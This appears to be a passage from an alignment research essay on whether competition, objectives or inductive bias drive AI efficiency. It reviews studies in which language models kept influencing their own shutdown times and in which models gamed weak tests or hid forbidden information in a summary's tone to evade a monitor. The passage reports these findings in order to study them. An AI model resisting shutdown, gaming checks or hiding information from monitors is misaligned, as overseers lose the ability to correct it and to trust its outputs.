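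Adding rivals to A removes 8 points of waste and switching to B removes 10, but doing both removes only 12. Competition therefore removes 8 points with A but only 2 with B. The interaction is the difference, $8 - 2 = 6$ points (some textbooks halve this figure). It means that rivals and a better learner partly substitute for each other, so there is no single answer to how much of the efficiency is due to competition.

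These numbers also would not prove that learners generally matter more than competition. The 7 points depend on which two architectures the experimenter picked, and the 5 points depend on how good the rivals were. Adding a third learner or a stronger rival could reverse which difference is larger.

In the self-play experiments, a rival also changes which situations the learner meets, and the middle column controls for this confound. The experimenter records every arrangement of shelves that the rival produced, then replays them in the same order to a new robot that trains alone. In the example, these arrangements account for 6 of learner A's 8 points, and the other 2 come from having a rival that reacts.

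Even this control is imperfect, because the recorded tasks could be easier than facing a live rival. A live rival puts shelves where the robot is about to go, whereas recorded shelves may block a corridor that the solitary robot never uses. The experimenter can reduce the problem by choosing recordings on which the solitary robot succeeds about as often as the other robot did against its rival. In a board game, another group could play saved opponents, which respond to each move but no longer learn.

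To measure the objective's effect, the experimenter can also vary the training warehouses. Half the robots would train with exits only in the north wall, and the rest with exits in every wall. If the objective is the main influence on how many plans the robots miss, the varied exits should sharply reduce missed plans, and the gaps between learners and between rival conditions should shrink.

Distinguishing B's 10% from its 8% at about two standard errors requires around 1,700 independent warehouses per group. The experimenter also has to train every group several times from different starting values, because the 2-point difference might otherwise reflect one network's lucky starting values, however many warehouses it is tested in.

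The measure must also stay the same when rivals are present. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) put language models under strong competitive pressure in debates and found that they became more hostile and did worse at the task. Those results concern how agents behave in front of rivals. Our experiment measures the lasting effects of training with rivals, so the final tests include no rivals.

A cheaper experiment could test inductive bias alone. The experimenter fine-tunes two copies of a language model on nearly identical tasks, but tells only one copy that its work is scored and that it should maximise the score. If the model has an inductive bias towards pursuing a single goal, the copy told about the score should learn faster than the other or do better on similar new tasks. But the instruction might only make the model imitate an ambitious person, so a positive result would need a follow-up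 experiment without that wording.

### One scale for bias and competition

Bias and competition both change the odds of one policy against another, so we can measure them in the same unit. Suppose a learner produces a wasteful policy 1,024 times as often as an efficient one. That is a bias of ten bits. If the efficient policy spreads faster by a fraction $s$ in each round of competition, its odds grow by a factor of $1+s$ per round, and the two policies become equally common after

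$$n = \frac{\ln 1{,}024}{\ln(1+s)}$$

rounds. An advantage of 1% cancels the bias after about 697 rounds, and an advantage of 10% after about 73. In bits, competition contributes about 0.014 per round in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

The objective can work much faster. If each training task doubles the odds of the efficient policy, ten tasks cancel the same bias.

The calculation assumes that both types persist. If only one training run in 1,025 produces the efficient policy, the chance that at least one of ten independently trained models has it is about 1%, so competition among them usually could not select it.

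The competition explanation also assumes faithful copying. Suppose the efficient policy has an advantage of 1%, but 1% of its copies revert to the wasteful policy in each round. Its growth factor is then $1.01 \times 0.99 = 0.9999$, so it slowly becomes rarer. With an advantage of 10%, a reversion rate of about 9% would stop its growth. If developers retrain every model from scratch and keep nothing from the winners, each round restarts at odds of 1 to 1,024, and the effect of competition never accumulates.

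Since models go through few releases and prompts go through many rounds, a strong bias would usually outweigh weak competition among models but not among prompts. But nobody has measured a frontier model's bias in bits, so the scale is more useful for designing experiments than for forecasting.

### Why the causes overlap

Competing developers choose the learning algorithms. If learner B is standard because companies that used A lost their customers, competition explains why B is in use, and B's inductive bias explains the policies it produces. The four-group experiment would show all 7 points as an effect of the learner.

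From the result, we could still predict that a company with no rivals would get B's level of efficiency if it trained B. Explaining how B became standard requires historical evidence, for example about whether developers adopted it because it generalised better or because it ran cheaply on the chips they already owned.

Pretraining causes a similar overlap. Language models learn from text written by humans, who were shaped by biological and cultural selection. The text includes negotiations, war histories and advice on beating other companies, so even a model that trains alone can pick up strategies that people developed by competing. Its bias towards those strategies comes before any reinforcement learning, but they were in the text partly because of rivalry between humans.

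An experimenter could pretrain two copies of a model, one on ordinary text and one on text without rivalry. Deleting every passage about rivals would also delete much of the planning, so the second collection should replace those passages with text about solitary planning, such as repair manuals and expedition diaries. If both models then pursue goals equally well, descriptions of competition were probably not essential. The Sokoban networks avoid this problem because they learned to plan without any human text, but humans still chose their architecture.

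### Agents without a preference about shutdown

Some researchers train agents to pass up gains. These agents make good test cases because we know what they are giving up and can observe whether further training or competition changes this behavior.

Thornley's work on incomplete preferences led to one such method, which aims to produce an agent that doesn't resist being switched off. The agent should have preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown at the same time, but none between those that end at different times. When it can choose how long to run, it should pick a length at random and then do the best work possible in that time. Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to do this in small grid worlds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning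 and language models.

The agent faces the same situation many times, and the method reduces the reward for a run length each time the agent chooses it. Suppose each earlier choice of a length multiplies its reward by 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long run three times and the short run never. If the agent would perform equally well by the standards of each length, another long run earns $0.9^3$, or 73%, of what a short run would.

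In the grid worlds, agents collected coins and could press a button that delayed shutdown. With an ordinary reward, each agent settled on one run length in every grid. With the new reward, agents divided their choices between run lengths. On grids they hadn't trained on, these agents collected 11% or 17% more of the coins available in their chosen time than ordinary agents did, depending on the training algorithm. They had done worse than ordinary agents on the training grids. The researchers suspect that choosing lengths at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

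The October 2026 revision of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports experiments on four fine-tuned language models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters. These experiments were rerun because the order of the options had partly driven the earlier results. In the reruns, the models chose fairly randomly between lengths and picked the better work at each length almost every time.

A harder test let the models influence when shutdown would happen. In one case, a model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, which allows work that scores 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, which allows work that scores 9. It can spend time on a script that raises the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but doing so lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, but the work is worse at either shutdown time, so an agent with the intended preferences should decline.

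| Model | Influenced shutdown after ordinary fine-tuning | Influenced shutdown after the new training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% |

Training weakened the tendency, but it persisted most of the time. The reductions were larger, between 17 and 27 points, when the gain in expected score was smaller. The models still influenced shutdown in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the work at one or both shutdown times and worsened it at neither, so training had not simply made them reluctant to act.

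The two kinds of fine-tuning used the same models and prompts, and neither involved rivals, so the objective caused the difference between the columns. But training never included gambles over shutdown times, so the transfer to this test depended on inductive bias. The same change in reward moved Gemma by 5 points and Granite by 20. This may reflect a difference between the learners, or Gemma may have started too close to 100% for a modest change in reward to have much effect.

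Krakovna and Kramar derived a tendency to avoid shutdown by assuming that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the right choices in training. Thorstad (2026) rejects this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, pointing out that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never met one. If the assumption held, training on one kind of shutdown choice would have no effect on others. The transfer in the four models is evidence against the assumption, but only weak evidence, because the test prompts closely resembled the training prompts.

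### What indifference to shutdown costs

Thorstad also argues that such agents have a high "safety tax", meaning they give up a lot of performance for safety. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields $L$ coins. An ordinary agent takes the long run and collects $L$. An agent that chooses each length half the time collects $(1+L)/2$ on average. With $L = 2$ it collects 1.5 coins instead of 2, and with $L = 100$ it collects 50.5 instead of 100.

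The number of lost coins can grow without limit, but the loss never exceeds half of the coins the agent could have collected when there are two equally likely lengths. With ten lengths, it could approach nine-tenths.

The agent has no preference between a short run with one coin and a long run with 100, so by its own preferences it has lost nothing. Pressing the button would be a better plan for its owner, but not for the agent. Any pressure to remove the restraint must therefore come from owners, developers or rivals.

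Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out gains from running longer. But they expect that agents in real use will face uncertain shutdown times and won't be able to choose freely how long they run. In that setting, an agent with the intended preferences only needs to refuse to give anything up to change those times. Thornley has argued that such an agent can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but nobody has yet tested this by measuring total performance.

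How fast competition would remove the restraint depends on how often the restraint lowers an agent's score. In the example with the script, an unrestrained agent has an expected score 7.8% higher. If every task were like that, and market odds grew in proportion to scores, unrestrained agents would go from 1% to 99% of the market in about 122 rounds. If only one task in a hundred were like that and the agents did equally well on the rest, it would take about 11,700 rounds. If restraint always halved an agent's output, ten rounds would cancel a 1,024 to 1 bias in favour of restraint.

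### Agents that look one step ahead

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained agents to forgo gains from long-term plans that their overseers do not understand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Under MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), an action gets credit only for its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but it relies on the overseer's foresight.

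In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the model's code then passes half of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. The total rewards are 1.4 and 1.9, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the tests is 0.9 in both cases, so training doesn't favour trivial ones.

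The results matched this reasoning. The ordinary model earned more measured reward, but the MONA model's code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both models received the same supervision and differed only in how far back training passed the reward. The ordinary model learned to cheat without competing against a rival, and changing the objective stopped the cheating.

A second test separates the objective from inductive bias. A model summarised loan applications and then used its own summaries to decide on them. In the invented data, the right decision could always be predicted from the applicant's nationality, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. Unlike the MONA model, the ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, and its decisions were better than they could have been without that information.

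In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid the information in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before reinforcement learning began, and that this limited what it tried. Because the objective would have rewarded an open mention, the explanation has to be inductive bias, including habits from earlier training.

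Farquhar and colleagues concede that agents trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way. A MONA agent would struggle to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, a strong move that top players first took for a blunder, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They do not recommend the method for current systems, whose risks they consider limited.

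Whether competition would remove this restraint depends on how buyers judge the product. Buyers who look only at the measured reward will choose the ordinary programmer with its trivial tests, while those with better tests of their own will choose the MONA programmer. But if no human can recognise the best plans in advance, even a careful buyer who sees the results may prefer the unrestrained agent.

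Developers could also weaken the restraint unintentionally. Human approval is expensive, so they may be tempted to replace it with an automatic estimate of results. When the researchers did this in the loan test, by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring that decision, the hidden use of nationality returned. A company that made this change to save money might still describe its training as short-sighted.

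### Rules that survive further training

Side constraints are rules about which actions an agent may take, regardless of what it could gain by breaking them. One way to add them is to train an unconstrained agent first, then train a second agent to copy the first except where the first breaks a rule. This takes roughly twice as much training, and it is safe only if the first agent does no damage before the second is ready.

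Existing experiments give mixed evidence on how long restraints last. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents first for safety and then for helpfulness, and much of the safety remained. Across training runs, however, larger gains in helpfulness went with larger losses in safety, and a linear relationship accounted for 77% of the variation. The paper also acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been too weak to disturb what the agents had learned about safety.

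In *LCO* (2026), several language-model agents competed to write the most engaging tweet. GPT-3.5 picked a winner in each round, and every agent saw the winning tweet before writing again. Ordinary agents scored 68.88% on a measure of harmful side effects, compared with 26.08% for agents with a method that enforces constraints. The constraints therefore still worked when agents saw their rivals' successes. But the contest did not replace losing agents, so it did not select against restrained ones.

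El and Zou trained models on an audience's choices, and harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour they measured, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Restraint seems more vulnerable when competition decides which behaviour training rewards than when it only changes what agents read, though the comparison is loose because the tasks, models and restraints differ.

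A direct test would start with agents trained to follow a restraint and continue their training under an objective that ignores it. Some would train alone, some on recorded situations, and some with live rivals. If the restraint fades equally fast in every group, the change of objective is responsible. If it fades only with live rivals, competition is responsible. If two architectures reach the same score but only one keeps the restraint, the difference is due to inductive bias. The experimenter should also vary how much the restraint lowers the score, because a restraint that never lowers it could survive under any explanation.

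### What developers and regulators could do

If the objective explains most of the efficiency, developers have the most direct control. They can include the restraint in the score and look for waste or misconduct in situations the score doesn't cover. Regulators should ask what training rewarded, who checked it, and whether a company's "human approval" depends on automatic measures of success, as in the altered loan test.

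If inductive bias matters more, developers should repeat their safety tests whenever they change the architecture or the pretraining data, even if the objective stays the same, because a restraint that works in one model may barely affect the next. Regulators should also not expect less rivalry between companies to make AI systems less efficient, since a state laboratory with no competitors would get much the same system from the same learner.

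If competition explains why AI systems are instrumentally efficient, a single careful developer may lose its market to others when restraint puts it at a disadvantage. Regulators can help by holding every seller to the same standard, or by making sellers pay for the harm that unrestrained agents cause. In the shutdown example, regulators would aim to cancel an advantage of 7.8% on the affected tasks. Developers and regulators should also expect more waste in fields without serious rivals, and should not rely on an AI system to find the best plan in those fields.

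If the interaction is large, different systems would need different policies. With the invented numbers above, removing rivals from training raises missed plans from 12% to 20% for learner A but only from 8% to 10% for learner B. A limit on self-play would make A noticeably less efficient and hardly affect B, so a regulator would need to know which learner a company uses before deciding whether to impose it.
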